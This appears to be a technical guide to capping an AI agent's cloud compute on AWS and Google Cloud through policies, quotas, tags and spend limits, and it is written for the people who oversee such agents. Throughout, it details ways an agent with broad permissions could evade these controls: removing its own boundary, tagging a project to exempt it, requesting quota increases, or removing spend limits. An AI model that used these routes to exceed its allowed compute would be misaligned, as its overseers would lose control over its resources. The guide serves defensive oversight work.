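In November 2025, AWS launched temporary delegation, which lets a software supplier set up its product in a customer's account without a permanent role (AWS, 2025). The supplier requests certain permissions for a limited time, and someone at the customer reviews and approves the request. According to AWS's *IAM temporary delegation*, the access can last at most 12 hours, or 4 if the account's root user approves it.

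Some products need access after setup, so the supplier can use its temporary permissions to create a role that outlasts them. AWS requires a permissions boundary on any such role. Siauw, Bansal and Botadra explain in *Streamline customer onboarding and accelerate time-to-value with AWS IAM temporary delegation* that the customer can review the boundary before approving the request.

Suppliers register these boundaries with AWS in advance, and AWS reviews them. According to AWS's *Understanding permissions*, nobody can edit a boundary once it is registered, and all the supplier's customers share the same one. A supplier that wants broader permissions has to register a new boundary and send each customer a new request. Registration therefore meets María's condition that nobody can edit the boundary policy, but it doesn't by itself prevent someone with enough permissions in the customer's account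 from removing the boundary from the role.

In an example from AWS, a supplier that processes data uses temporary permissions to create virtual machines, a storage bucket and a permanent role. The role's boundary allows it to start and stop machines and to read and write data, but not to create machines. Because the role can never run more machines than already exist, the boundary limits the amount of compute, which permissions usually can't do. A similar boundary could limit an agent with a regular workload, provided it doesn't allow the agent to change a machine's type.

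Early users include Databricks, which sells data and AI software, and HashiCorp, whose HCP Terraform service sets up cloud infrastructure from code. HashiCorp's *AWS permission delegation now generally available in HCP Terraform* describes the feature as a way to reduce setup work. Only Amazon's own products and approved suppliers can make these requests, so a company can't use the feature to set a boundary for its own agent. But the company can copy the practice of issuing a new policy under a dated name instead of editing the old one.

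Approving a supplier's request is itself an IAM action, so a customer's agent with every IAM permission might be able to do it. The supplier can't receive permissions that the approver lacks, but an agent with a broad role could still grant many. Companies should allow only people to approve these requests.

### When to use a boundary and when to use an SCP

| | Service control policy | Permissions boundary |
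|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every user and role in the member accounts below it, including root users | One user or role |
| Roles the agent creates | Covers them automatically | Covers them only if a rule requires the boundary |
| Owner | The management account or a delegated administrator | Ideally a central security team, but anyone in the account with the right IAM permissions can change it |
| How long it lasts | Until someone with authority over the organization's policies changes it | Until someone in the account removes, replaces or edits it |
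| Maximum size | 10,240 characters, with up to 10 policies at each level | 6,144 characters, with one boundary per user or role |

AWS considers SCPs better than permissions boundaries for restricting developers, because one SCP covers every principal in the account. It usually recommends boundaries for the roles that developers create, not for the developers themselves, whose varied work could require a policy longer than the 6,144-character limit. AWS does advise putting a boundary on every agent role, but an agent with a narrow job is less likely to need such a long policy. An agent that creates roles needs limits on its own role as well as on the new ones.

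If an account contains only the agent and its workloads, an SCP is the better way to limit regions and instance types, because an administrator role inside the account can't remove it. A boundary is more useful when roles in the same account need different limits. For example, a company might let its engineers launch GPU machines but restrict the agent's roles to small ones.

A company can also use an SCP to protect its permissions boundaries, with an exception for the security team's role. An agent that gains administrator permissions in the account then still can't remove the boundary or create a role without it, unless it can use the exempt role.

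## How do Google Cloud organization policies limit what a project can create?

A Google Cloud organization policy restricts how resources can be configured, regardless of who requests them, whereas an SCP limits what principals can do. Google Cloud describes IAM as focusing on "who" and organization policy as focusing on "what".

If a policy on a project permits virtual machines only in Frankfurt, Google refuses when the agent's service account asks for one in Iowa. It would also refuse an engineer or, as the cloud security company Native Security notes, the project's owner. An agent therefore can't get around this limit by switching to a more powerful service account, as long as it stays in the same project and the new account can't change the policy.

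An organization policy also restricts principals from outside the organization, which SCPs don't. A contractor's service account with a role in the project can't launch a machine in Iowa either. But the policy doesn't apply to what the agent's service account does in another company's project.

### Boolean, list, managed and custom constraints

Each organization policy enforces a single constraint, Google's term for a particular restriction. A boolean constraint, such as the one that blocks the creation of service accounts, is either on or off. A list constraint takes values that an administrator allows or denies, such as regions, and an allow list denies everything that isn't on it. According to Google Cloud's *Using constraints*, one policy can list up to 500 values.

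Google writes the managed constraints, and customers write custom constraints for cases that Google hasn't covered. A custom constraint is either on or off, like a boolean constraint. Google is replacing its older managed constraints, which it now calls legacy, with versions that work better with its testing tools. The legacy constraints still include the main ones on services and locations.

By default, organization policies place few limits on what a new project can create. Google Cloud's *Organization policy constraints* lists 20 constraints that restrict something even if nobody sets a policy, but none of them limits the regions or machine sizes a project can use.

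### The constraints that limit compute

The broadest limit is the list constraint gcp.restrictServiceUsage, which lets an administrator choose which Google Cloud services a project may use. If the allow list for an agent's project contains only Compute Engine (Google's virtual machine service) and Cloud Storage, the agent can't use Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running AI models. An allow list also blocks services that Google adds later.

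A similar constraint, serviceuser.services, is much weaker. It prevents people from enabling certain services, but services already enabled in the project stay enabled. It also works only as a deny list, and Google Cloud decides which services can appear on it.

If the agent does need Vertex AI, the constraint vertexai.allowedModels limits which models it can use there. This matters because an agent that sends work to a hosted model uses compute without launching a machine. The similarly named vertexai.allowedGenAIModels covers only Google's own models, so a company that relies on it leaves other developers' models available.

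The constraint gcp.resourceLocations limits where a project can create resources. Google uses the value "us" for resources that span several American regions, so denying it doesn't block a machine in a single region such as us-east1. The value group in:us-locations covers every location in the country. Google maintains these groups and recommends them over individual location names. The constraint works only for services that support it.

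Only one of Google's own constraints restricts machine types, and it blocks those that don't comply with FIPS, a set of US government security standards. A company that wants to stop its agent from creating large machines has to write a custom constraint.

### A custom constraint and two requests

A custom constraint can test only the fields that a service makes available. Google Cloud's *Custom constraints* lists the fields for Compute Engine, which include a machine's type, its zone (a location within a region), and the type and number of its accelerators, such as GPUs. This constraint permits two small machine types:

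```yaml
name: organizations/123456789012/customConstraints/custom.smallMachinesOnly
resourceTypes: compute.googleapis.com/Instance
methodTypes:
- CREATE
- UPDATE
condition: "resource.machineType.endsWith('/machineTypes/e2-medium') || resource.machineType.endsWith('/machineTypes/e2-standard-2')"
actionType: ALLOW
displayName: Small machines only
description: Ask the cloud team if you need a larger machine.
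```

The symbol || means "or". The constraint has no effect until an administrator creates an organization policy that enforces it, for example on a folder called Agents.

The agent first requests an e2-standard-2, which has two virtual processors, in a project in that folder. The machine type ends with one of the two permitted names, so the condition is true and Google creates the machine if the agent's role also allows it.

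The agent then asks for an a3-highgpu-8g, a machine with eight GPUs. Because the constraint's action is ALLOW, Google blocks every machine that doesn't meet the condition, including this one. The agent gets an error message that includes the constraint's description. Google Cloud suggests that the description explain how to resolve the problem. A sentence telling the agent to ask the cloud team may prevent some pointless retries.

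An ALLOW constraint blocks new machine families by default when Google introduces them, whereas a DENY constraint that named today's GPU machines would let new ones through. Google's example allows only machine types whose names start with "n2d". That keeps the agent within one family but allows every size in it, including the largest.

Google's example also applies only when someone creates a machine. A constraint that covers updates as well can catch changes to an existing machine. AWS customers need a rule on the modify-instance action to do the same. Trying to convert a permitted machine to a forbidden type would be a sensible way to test the constraint.

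A custom constraint on the number of accelerators can limit each machine to one GPU, for example, but like an SCP, it can't count machines. The quota therefore has to limit the agent's total number of GPUs.

Resources other than machines need constraints too. Google Cloud's *Services that support custom constraints* has separate entries for groups of machines in Google Kubernetes Engine, training jobs in Vertex AI, programs on Cloud Run (which runs code without a server to manage) and data-processing jobs in Dataflow. Each has its own fields, so the company has to write a separate constraint for each service that the agent may use. In March 2026, the document had no entry for Cloud TPU, the service that rents out Google's own AI chips. If an agent needs only ordinary machines, leaving all these services off the list of permitted services is easier than writing a constraint for each. Google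 Cloud also allows only 20 custom constraints for most types of resource.

### How a lower policy changes an inherited one

By default, a project inherits the organization policies set above it. But an administrator can set a policy on the project itself that loosens or tightens the limit for the same constraint.

Suppose a company sets these policies for the constraint on locations:

- The organization allows Frankfurt and the Netherlands.
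- The Agents folder merges its policy with the organization's and denies the Netherlands.

Projects in the folder can then use only Frankfurt. The next table shows what happens if someone adds a policy to the agent's project, under Google Cloud's rules for evaluating the hierarchy.

| Policy on the agent's project | Where the project can create resources |
|---|---|
| None | Frankfurt |
| Merges with the folder's policy and allows Iowa | Frankfurt and Iowa |
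| Merges with the folder's policy and allows the Netherlands | Frankfurt |
| Replaces the folder's policy and allows the Netherlands | The Netherlands |
| Restores Google's default | Anywhere |

A policy merges with the inherited one only if its inheritFromParent setting is true. Otherwise it replaces the inherited policy.

Merging list policies combines their allowed values, so the project can also use Iowa. This couldn't happen on AWS, where every level has to allow an action. Denied values take precedence when policies merge, so the folder's denial of the Netherlands still applies under the third policy in the table. It doesn't apply under the fourth, which overrides the folder's policy altogether. An explicit denial at the top of the tree is therefore weaker than a Deny statement in an SCP.

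Boolean policies never merge, so if the Agents folder turns a boolean constraint on and the project turns it off, it is off for that project. The same should apply to the custom constraint on machine types, since it is also either on or off. One short policy on the project would then make the eight-GPU machine available to the agent.

To find out which limits apply to an agent, an administrator should check the effective policy on the agent's own project, because the organization's policy may be correct and still have no effect on that project. Google's command-line tool can show the effective policy, including what the project inherits.

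### Who can set a policy

A lower policy can cancel a higher one, so the limit depends on who can set policies on the project. Setting them requires the Organization Policy Administrator role or a custom role with the same permissions. An ordinary project owner doesn't have these permissions. If the agent's service account has them, the agent can remove its own limits.

Google grants this role at the level of the organization, so by default whoever has it can change policies everywhere in the organization. *Scoped Organizational Policy Constraints Administration* (Knoll, 2026) shows how to limit the role's scope. In its example, the service account that deploys a team's software gets the role only for folders and projects with a certain tag. The team can then set constraints on its own projects without affecting anyone else's.

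This arrangement is convenient for a team of engineers but unsuitable for an agent. Knoll's example uses the role to turn on a security requirement for virtual machines, and the same permission would let the deployment account turn it off. If an agent can change the code that this account deploys, it may be able to change the policies on its own project without holding the role. A company that delegates the role this way should exclude the agent's projects.

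Some other permissions have a similar effect. Anyone who can edit the organization's allow policy can grant the Organization Policy Administrator role to anyone, including themselves. An agent that can move its project to another folder may no longer be subject to the original folder's policies. Google Cloud blocks moves to other organizations by default, but its constraints on moves don't apply within an organization.

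The same problem arises if the agent can create projects outside the Agents folder, because those projects don't inherit the folder's policies. By default, everyone in a new organization's domain can create projects. The company can remove the agent's permission to create projects outside the folder, or set the limits on the whole organization and make exceptions for teams that need more.

### How tags change which rule applies

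Administrators often make those exceptions with tags. A tag is a key-value label on a resource, such as environment: production. Projects inherit tags from their folder and organization. An organization policy can contain a rule that applies only to resources with a certain tag.

In an example from Google Cloud's *Scope organization policies with tags*, a policy allows resources in us-east1 and also allows us-west1 for any resource with the tag `location: us-west1`. Someone who attaches this tag to a project can therefore let it create resources in a second region without editing the policy.

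A company might likewise enforce the machine constraint on the whole organization and turn it off for projects with the tag large-machines: approved. If the agent can attach that tag to its project, it can exempt the project from the limit and launch the eight-GPU machine, even without the Organization Policy Administrator role.

Applying a constraint only to tagged projects is usually worse. Orca Security, another cloud security company, points out that such a rule doesn't cover projects without any tags. Orca recommends applying the constraint to everything except resources with an explicit exemption. This also suits an agent that can create projects, because a new project is limited from the start unless it inherits an exemption.

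Google Cloud describes a stricter version, in which a policy denies a service to every project that lacks a certain tag. This works well for expensive compute services if only a human can attach the tag.

Managed and custom constraints can also depend on tags on individual resources, including virtual machines, so an administrator needs to check who can tag a machine as well as who can tag a project. Knoll's narrowed administrator role has the same weakness, because if the agent can attach the tag that marks the role's scope, it can bring more projects under the role.

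The simplest way to set the agent's limits is with unconditional rules on a separate folder, rather than with tags. Any tags the agent attaches then have no effect on those rules.

### Existing machines keep running

New organization policies usually don't affect existing resources. Google Cloud says a resource that already breaks a new rule counts as a violation but keeps working, and someone has to fix it manually. Google chose this so that a new policy wouldn't suddenly shut down a customer's business.

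If an agent already has ten GPU machines when the company enforces the constraint on machine types, all ten keep running, but Google will refuse an eleventh. If the constraint covers updates, it also blocks any change to the ten machines unless the change fixes the violation.

Google labels the constraints that also affect existing resources. One of them revokes existing public access to stored files, and another blocks connections from existing code repositories to unapproved addresses. Neither reduces the number of machines an agent is running. The constraint on services may be more disruptive than most because it governs whether a project can use a service, not only what the project can create. Before denying Compute Engine to a project with running machines, an administrator should find out whether the policy would also block requests to stop them.

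A company should therefore set its policies before it gives the agent access. If the agent is already at work, someone needs to list its resources and delete those that break the rules. In an emergency, a policy change can take up to 15 minutes to have its full effect, and it won't stop the machines the agent is already running.

Administrators can test a policy in dry-run mode, in which Google logs violations but doesn't block them. A trial over a few weeks of the agent's normal work would show whether a list of permitted machine types is too short. The company then has to remember to enforce the policy.

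### Limits on the agent's own identity

Google has separate controls for which actions an agent can take, where it can take them and which roles it can receive.

An IAM deny policy blocks chosen permissions for chosen principals, even if their roles grant those permissions. Like an organization policy, it can apply to an organization, a folder or a project. It is the closest thing on Google Cloud to a Deny statement in an SCP, because granting the agent another role doesn't override it. A company could use one to stop the agent from creating projects or attaching tags. Deny policies support many permissions but not all, so the administrator has to check first that each one is supported.

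A deny policy that names only the agent's service account doesn't apply if the agent switches to another account. It is safer to deny the permission to everyone except a small group of human administrators, because that also covers service accounts created later. Denials can also depend on tags, according to Google Cloud's *Services that support tags*, so the same caution applies about who can attach tags.

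A principal access boundary policy limits which resources a set of principals can access, unlike an AWS permissions boundary, which limits actions. If the boundary for an agent's service account contains only one project, the agent can't use a role that someone gives it in another project, even one that belongs to a different company. This covers the gap that organization policies leave when an agent works outside its own organization. The boundary doesn't restrict what the agent does inside the permitted project, and Google doesn't enforce these boundaries for every permission.

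The third control is a custom constraint on role grants. Google Cloud's *Use custom organization policies for allow policies* explains how a company can limit which roles anyone may grant in a project, and to whom. For example, if a constraint on the Agents folder permitted only two narrow roles, an agent that gained permission to edit its project's allow policy still couldn't make itself an owner.

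These constraints can distinguish between types of principal, including the dedicated agent identities that Google now offers, so a company can forbid powerful roles for agents but still allow them for its engineers. But an agent that uses an ordinary service account counts as a service account, so a rule for agent identities won't cover it.

The conditions are easy to get wrong, because one request can grant roles to several principals. Google Cloud gives an example of a rule meant to keep outsiders from receiving roles. If the rule checks only that at least one of the principals belongs to the organization, an outsider can get a role alongside an employee, so the rule has to check that all of them belong.

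A constraint on role grants applies only to changes, so it doesn't remove an Owner role that the agent already has or inherits from the organization. The constraint can also interfere with Google's own services, some of which receive a role automatically when someone creates a resource or enables a service. If the constraint forbids that role, the whole operation may fail. Google Cloud suggests using tags to turn the constraint off briefly and then back on. A human should do this, preferably while the agent isn't running.

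Automatic grants can also give an agent more access than anyone intended. Unless a policy prevents it, the default service account that Google creates for a project's virtual machines receives the Editor role, which permits changes to most of the project's resources. An agent running on such a machine can use that role even if its own service account has a much narrower one. One constraint stops the automatic grant, and Google Cloud now includes it in the baseline it sets up for customers. A newer constraint also prevents anyone from giving these default accounts the Editor or Owner role later.

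## How much compute do service quotas and spending limits allow, and who can raise them?

A quota caps how much of a resource an account or project can use at once, while a spending limit caps how much it can spend over a period, usually a month. An agent whose quota allows one GPU machine can't start a second, but it can keep the first running all year. An agent with a large quota and a spending limit of $1,000 a month could start twenty of these machines and use up the money in under an hour.

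Google Cloud says its quotas protect all its customers from unforeseen spikes in usage. Providers didn't design quotas to restrain agents. A customer can request a higher quota, and both providers also raise some quotas as a customer's use grows. A quota therefore works as a limit on an agent only if the company knows the quota's current value and who can change it.

### What a quota of 192 vCPUs allows on AWS

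AWS measures EC2 quotas in virtual processors (vCPUs), even for machines whose GPUs do nearly all the computing. According to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, an account has ten of these quotas in each region, one for each group of machine types. The P group includes the main GPU machines for AI training, and the Trn group has machines with AWS's own training chips. Stopped machines don't count towards the quota, but running machines do, as does any capacity the account has reserved, even if nobody is using it.

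The default quota is 5 vCPUs for the Standard group of ordinary machines and 0 for each of the other nine groups. The sample SCP for the Agents OU lets an agent launch any number of t3.large machines in Frankfurt, but the default quota lets it run only two, because a third would bring the total to 6 vCPUs. Even without the SCP, the agent couldn't launch a GPU machine, because the default quota for those is 0. A new or little-used account may have a lower quota than the default.

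Suppose AWS has raised the P quota to 192 vCPUs in one region. That is enough for one p5.48xlarge, the eight-GPU machine that the SCP blocked. If the machine runs for a month (730 hours), the agent gets 5,840 GPU-hours.

Researchers usually measure AI training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The p5.48xlarge uses Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Training jobs never reach the peak, so assume 40% of it, a reasonable figure for a well-run job. The month's total is then:

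8 GPUs × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.63 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 8.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

For comparison, OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. The machine would need about three years to match that.

An account can get a different total from the same quota, because it can switch between machine types in the same group without a new request. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* gives the example of replacing two older 96-vCPU machines with one newer 192-vCPU machine. The table applies the same assumptions to four ways of using the quota.

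| Machines | GPUs | GPU-hours a month | Approximate FLOP a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two p4d.24xlarge | 16 A100 | 11,680 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| One p5.48xlarge | 8 H100 | 5,840 | 8 × 10²¹ |
| Twelve p5.4xlarge | 12 H100 | 8,760 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| One p6-b200.48xlarge | 8 B200 | 5,840 | 1.9 × 10²² |

The B200 machine does almost four times as much computing as the two A100 machines under the same quota. An agent could also get 50% more H100s by choosing twelve small machines instead of one large one. The twelve would probably fall short of the estimate on a single large training run, because GPUs in separate machines exchange data more slowly, but they would suit work that divides easily. Using 8-bit precision could roughly double the totals for the newer GPUs.

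A company can get a firmer figure for how much compute a quota allows by combining it with an SCP that permits only certain instance types. If the SCP permits only the p5.48xlarge, a quota of 192 vCPUs allows eight H100s.

### How regions and Spot machines add to the total

AWS applies each quota separately in each region. If the account has a P quota of 192 vCPUs in each of three regions, the agent can run three of the large machines at once.

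The quotas described so far cover On-Demand machines, which customers pay for by the second at a fixed price. AWS also sells spare capacity at a discount as Spot machines, which it can take back at short notice. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* lists separate quotas for them, also set in vCPUs per region. The default Spot quota for the P group is 0 as well, but if AWS has raised it to 192, the agent can run a Spot machine in each region alongside the On-Demand one.

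| Quotas of 192 vCPUs for the P group | p5.48xlarge machines | GPU-hours a month | Approximate FLOP a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-Demand in one region | 1 | 5,840 | 8 × 10²¹ |
| On-Demand in three regions | 3 | 17,520 | 2.5 × 10²² |
| On-Demand and Spot in three regions | 6 | 35,040 | 5 × 10²² |

With six machines, the agent could match the compute used to train GPT-3 in a little over six months. An administrator who checked only the On-Demand quota in one region would have seen a sixth of the compute the agent could use.

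These totals are upper bounds for the P group only. AWS may have no machines of that type free in a region, and it can interrupt the Spot machines. An account with a quota for Trainium machines or for the smaller GPU machines in the G group could run those too. Managed machine-learning services also have their own quotas.

### Google Cloud's regional and project-wide GPU quotas

Google Cloud counts GPUs directly for most GPU machines, which makes its quotas easier to interpret. A project has a quota for each GPU model in each region, and another called "GPUs (all regions)" that limits its total number of GPUs of all types. Google Cloud's *GPU quota errors* confirms that Google enforces both and gives a different error for each.

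The project-wide quota prevents an agent from getting more GPUs by spreading them across regions, as it can on AWS. If a project has a quota of eight H100s in each of three regions and a project-wide quota of eight GPUs, the agent can run eight H100s in total. With equivalent regional quotas on AWS, it could run 24. The project-wide quota counts a small GPU the same as a large one, so it works best alongside the quotas for individual GPU models.

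Google Cloud has separate regional quotas for Spot machines too, but only for projects that request them. Until a project does, according to Google Cloud, its Spot machines use its standard quota. After Google grants a Spot quota in a region, Spot machines there count only towards that quota, which leaves the whole standard quota for ordinary machines. A project with a standard quota of eight GPUs in a region can therefore raise its regional total to sixteen by requesting eight Spot GPUs. Google's description of the project-wide GPU quota suggests that it covers Spot GPUs as well, so a project-wide quota of eight would still limit the project to eight GPUs, but an administrator should test this before relying on it.

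Google has no standard quota for some recent GPUs, including the H200 and B200. It has quotas for these GPUs only for committed use, where the customer signs up for a minimum amount, and for Spot and similar temporary machines. TPUs, Google's own AI chips, have separate quotas for each version and region, and the project-wide GPU quota doesn't limit them.

New projects may not be allowed any GPUs. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user who wanted one GPU to adapt a speech model describes a project-wide quota of zero. Google's web form would accept only a value "between 0 and 0", and Google automatically rejected a request from the command line. Even a small request from a paying customer can therefore fail, though one user's experience doesn't show how Google treats established business customers.

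### What happens if the agent can create projects or accounts

On Google Cloud, use in one project doesn't reduce the quota available in another. An agent with access to ten projects, each with a project-wide quota of eight GPUs, could therefore run 80 GPUs.

An agent that created new projects would probably get CPUs before it got GPUs, since new projects may start with a GPU quota of zero. Google also limits how many projects a customer can create, but Google controls that limit, so removing the agent's permission to create projects is safer.

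AWS quotas likewise apply to each account separately. Accounts in an organization are normally created from the management account, where the agent should have no role, so automated quota increases are a more likely problem than an agent creating accounts. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* recommends request templates, which submit a standard set of quota increase requests for each new account in the organization. A template written for a machine-learning team could include the same GPU quota request for an account meant for an agent. A company that uses templates should check them before it creates the agent's account.

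### Who can ask AWS for a larger quota

Any principal with the right permission can request a quota increase through the website or from the command line. In an AWS example, an ordinary user requests more network addresses with one command that specifies the quota, the region and the new value. AWS records who made the request. An agent can run the same command if its role has the permission, which AdministratorAccess includes.

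AWS says it often approves small quota increases automatically, while support staff may need to review larger ones. Staff might approve, deny or partly approve a request, and an increase can take a couple of days to take effect.

This process doesn't require approval from the customer's own security team. AWS staff can consider the account's circumstances, but they have no obvious way to know that the company wanted a particular role to stay within 192 vCPUs. AWS recommends describing the intended use to speed up a GPU request, and a language model can easily write a plausible description. The human administrator therefore controls these requests only if the agent's role can't make them or use another role that can.

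An agent can also request a larger quota by opening a support case, which AWS uses for services that aren't yet in its quota system. This requires a different permission, so an agent blocked from making quota requests can still ask for more if it is allowed to open support cases. The sample SCP for the Agents OU blocks neither, because it exempts customer support from its region rule and doesn't restrict quota requests in Frankfurt. An administrator role in an account in that OU could therefore request a larger quota for the two permitted machine types. A company can add a Deny for these requests to the SCP.

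### Quotas that rise without a request

An agent's quotas may change even if it can't request an increase. AWS says EC2 automatically increases On-Demand quotas based on usage and adjusts Spot quotas in the same way. AWS doesn't publish how much usage leads to an increase or how large the increase will be. An agent that runs steadily close to its quota could get a higher one without anyone requesting it.

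A quota of zero should be less likely to grow this way, because an account can't build up usage of machines it can't launch. Quotas that the company has already raised for real work are the most likely to grow. The company could catch an increase by comparing the agent's quotas with their expected values every week or so. AWS can also send an alarm when usage approaches a quota, which gives the company a chance to investigate the agent's activity before the quota grows.

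A second kind of automatic increase is optional. In October 2025, AWS introduced Service Quotas Automatic Management, which warns customers when they are close to a quota. On 25 November, AWS (2025) announced that the feature could also raise quotas based on usage. Its two modes are Notify Only and Notify and Auto-Adjust (AWS, *Service Quotas Automatic Management*). In the second mode, AWS requests an increase when usage passes a threshold of 80% or 95%.

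An automated process then approves or rejects the request without a support case. AWS says it may apply stricter criteria to these requests than to manual ones, and it doesn't give detailed reasons for a rejection.

Automatic Management covers only some quotas. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions* directs customers to a list in the AWS console of the quotas the feature supports in their account and region. Being on the list doesn't guarantee approval. An administrator should check whether the quotas for P, G and Trn machines are on it before an agent gets access to the account.

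Wittig (2026), in *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas*, tested AWS's automatic quota adjustment by creating 50 interfaces in AppSync, a service that connects apps to data, to reach his quota. AWS didn't raise the quota, and he was still waiting for an explanation when he wrote. He also found that the feature supported only three quotas for the database DynamoDB and could adjust none of them, and that AWS took one to three hours to detect that usage had reached a quota. His test involved a minor quota in the feature's first months, so it is weak evidence about GPU quotas in late 2026.

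Wittig shows that one command turns on automatic quota increases for a whole account, and an agent with a broad role could run it. Even if a human turned them on, the quota would rise with the agent's usage and would no longer work as a ceiling. AWS warns customers who automate quota requests about "a growth feedback loop". If AWS doubled a quota of 192 vCPUs three times, for example, the agent would have 1,536. The safe setting for an agent's account is Notify Only, and the agent shouldn't have permission to change it.

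Google Cloud says its quotas might also increase as a customer uses more, and it offers automatic increases based on usage. Google sometimes changes the default quotas for everyone. It rolls out these changes gradually, and during a rollout the website may show a new value before it takes effect.

### Which Google Cloud roles can change a quota

Four of Google Cloud's predefined roles include permission to change quotas: Owner, Editor, Quota Administrator and Service Usage Admin. Quota Administrator is meant for this purpose. An administrator can grant it for a project, folder or the whole organization, and a project's owner can grant it within the project.

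The Editor role is the main concern because companies often give it to software that needs to create many kinds of resources. The default service account for virtual machines may also have it, so an agent running on such a machine could use that role to ask Google for a larger quota, even if the company meant the agent to manage only files.

The Service Usage Admin role has a similarly misleading name. A company might grant it so that an agent can turn on the services it needs, but Google Cloud's *Service Usage roles and permissions* shows that the role also includes every permission in the Cloud Quotas system.

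Google, like AWS, decides whether to grant each request, so holding one of these roles doesn't guarantee an increase. To stop an agent from requesting increases, a company can give it narrower predefined roles or a custom role without the two permissions that Google Cloud requires for quota adjustments, serviceusage.quotas.update and cloudquotas.quotas.update. Removing the Editor role from the default service account is just as important.

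### How to lower a quota

Lowering a quota is more awkward on AWS than on Google Cloud. AWS's *Request a Quota Increase with Service Quotas* says the value entered in the request form must be greater than the current one. A customer who wants a lower quota has to open a support case and give the quota's name and region. It would be sensible to ask in the same case whether EC2's automatic increases will still apply afterwards.

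It is hard to turn an old account into a tightly limited one. An account that a machine-learning team has used for years may have large quotas in several regions, and lowering each one takes a separate request. A new account has a quota of zero for GPU machines, so it is usually a better place for an agent.

Administrators can request decreases to Google Cloud quotas through the same system as increases. For a project that doesn't need GPUs, an administrator can set "GPUs (all regions)" to zero, which covers every GPU model in every region. Anyone with permission to change quotas can then request an increase, so the administrator also has to make sure the agent has none of the four roles that grant this permission.

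Lowering a quota prevents new machines from starting but doesn't shut down those already running. If an agent is using 16 GPUs when the quota drops to 8, someone still has to stop the extra machines.

### AWS spend limits

AWS is now releasing to a small number of customers a setup in which it manages the organization's policies itself. The customer works in "projects", which are subject to SCPs and so seem to be member accounts under another name. One SCP stops everyone in a project from leaving the organization, and the customer can't change it.

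In this setup, a project's owner can set a monthly pre-tax spend limit. If costs reach the limit, AWS pauses the project and stops all its resources. The owner can also turn on three controls that take effect earlier.

| When | Control | Effect on virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 days before the project would reach its limit | Stop new resources | An SCP blocks launches, but running machines continue |
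| About 5 days before | Pause idle resources | AWS pauses machines that have done almost nothing for 14 days |
| About 4 days before | Pause top cost drivers | AWS copies the disks of the most expensive machines and then terminates those machines |
| At the limit | Always on | AWS stops everything in the project |

AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* includes the text of the SCPs. The longest one blocks launching or starting EC2 machines, creating Lambda functions, and creating training jobs in SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service. It also blocks many actions that have little to do with compute. Shorter policies stop the project from running its existing Lambda functions or using models hosted on SageMaker or Bedrock, another AWS service for AI models.

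Blocking the start action helps limit an agent because changing a machine's type normally requires stopping and restarting it. Once the SCP applies, the agent can't change a small machine to a large type and then start it.

AWS also says the SCP stops auto-scaling groups, which add machines automatically when demand rises, from launching new ones. But these groups normally launch machines through a service-linked role, which SCPs don't restrict, so a company should test whether an existing group can still grow.

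The lowest spend limit is $20 or AWS's conservative estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is greater. The estimate accounts for running resources, and if the previous month's activity was high, that becomes the minimum. An owner may be unable to set a tight limit just after an agent has run up a large bill, so it is better to set one before the agent starts work.

Everyone with access to the project can see the spend limit, but only owners can manage it. An owner can raise it at any time with immediate effect, or remove it, after which AWS stops monitoring the project's costs. AWS staff review requests for larger quotas, but not changes to the spend limit. An agent with an owner's access could therefore remove its own limit in moments, so it needs a separate identity without that access.

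Someone also has to watch the project. If nobody reactivates a paused project within 90 days, AWS permanently deletes its data.

### What a spend limit does about a sudden burst

The early controls suit costs that rise gradually. If an agent spends $30 a day against a $600 limit, AWS can forecast two weeks ahead that the project will reach it, which gives the controls time to work.

A burst of heavy use, however, can pass a $1,000 limit within a day. RunsOn, a company whose software runs developers' automated jobs on AWS, lists the p5.48xlarge at $55.04 an hour On-Demand and a one-week average of about $20.80 an hour as a Spot machine. One On-Demand machine would take about 18 hours to pass the limit. Six machines, three of each kind, would cost about $228 an hour and pass it in less than five hours.

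AWS can act only once it has the cost data. Its page on spend limits gives no figure for the delay in getting that data, but describes the limits as a type of AWS Budgets, its older cost-tracking tool. AWS Budgets has normally updated its figures up to three times a day, about 8 to 12 hours apart. The table shows how much the agent could use after reaching the limit and before AWS reacts, for several possible delays.

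| Delay | One machine | Six machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $55 (8 GPU-hours) | $228 (48 GPU-hours) |
| 8 hours | $440 (64 GPU-hours) | $1,820 (384 GPU-hours) |
| 12 hours | $660 (96 GPU-hours) | $2,730 (576 GPU-hours) |
| 24 hours | $1,321 (192 GPU-hours) | $5,460 (1,152 GPU-hours) |

The early controls would add little here. The project could exceed all three of their thresholds between updates, and the control on idle machines is based on the last 14 days, so it wouldn't affect a busy new one.

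A formula shows how the two kinds of limit combine. In the worst case, the GPU-hours that an agent can get from a burst are:

H = L / p + N × d

- L is the spending limit.
- p is the price of one GPU for one hour.
- N is the largest number of GPUs that the quota allows at once.
- d is the delay in hours before the provider stops the machines.

For one p5.48xlarge, p is $6.88 and N is 8. With a limit of $1,000 and a delay of 12 hours, the agent gets 145 GPU-hours before it reaches the limit and 96 afterwards, or 241 in total. Cutting the limit to $20 reduces the first part to about 3 GPU-hours, but only a smaller quota or a faster reaction reduces the 96. A company worried about a burst should therefore deal with the quota first. With AWS's default quota of zero for GPU machines, N is zero and this kind of burst can't happen.

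AWS may cover some or all of the costs above the spend limit. It calls the limit the most a customer will pay, and its rules for reactivating a paused project mention usage "that was not charged". If it does cover them, the limit controls the company's bill better than it controls the agent's compute use, because the agent has already used the extra compute.

### Budget actions on AWS

Most AWS customers don't have spend limits yet, but they can build something similar with AWS Budgets. The technology news site InfoQ (2023) describes it as a service that sends an alert when costs pass a threshold. Its budget actions can also attach an IAM policy to chosen users and roles, attach an SCP, or stop chosen EC2 machines. The company decides whether an action runs automatically or waits for a person's approval.

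None of these actions fully stops an agent that has already launched machines. A policy that denies launches leaves existing machines running. The action that stops machines covers only those an administrator listed in advance, not those the agent launches later. The company needs another way to find and stop those, such as a program in a different account. Budget actions also depend on the same delayed cost data.

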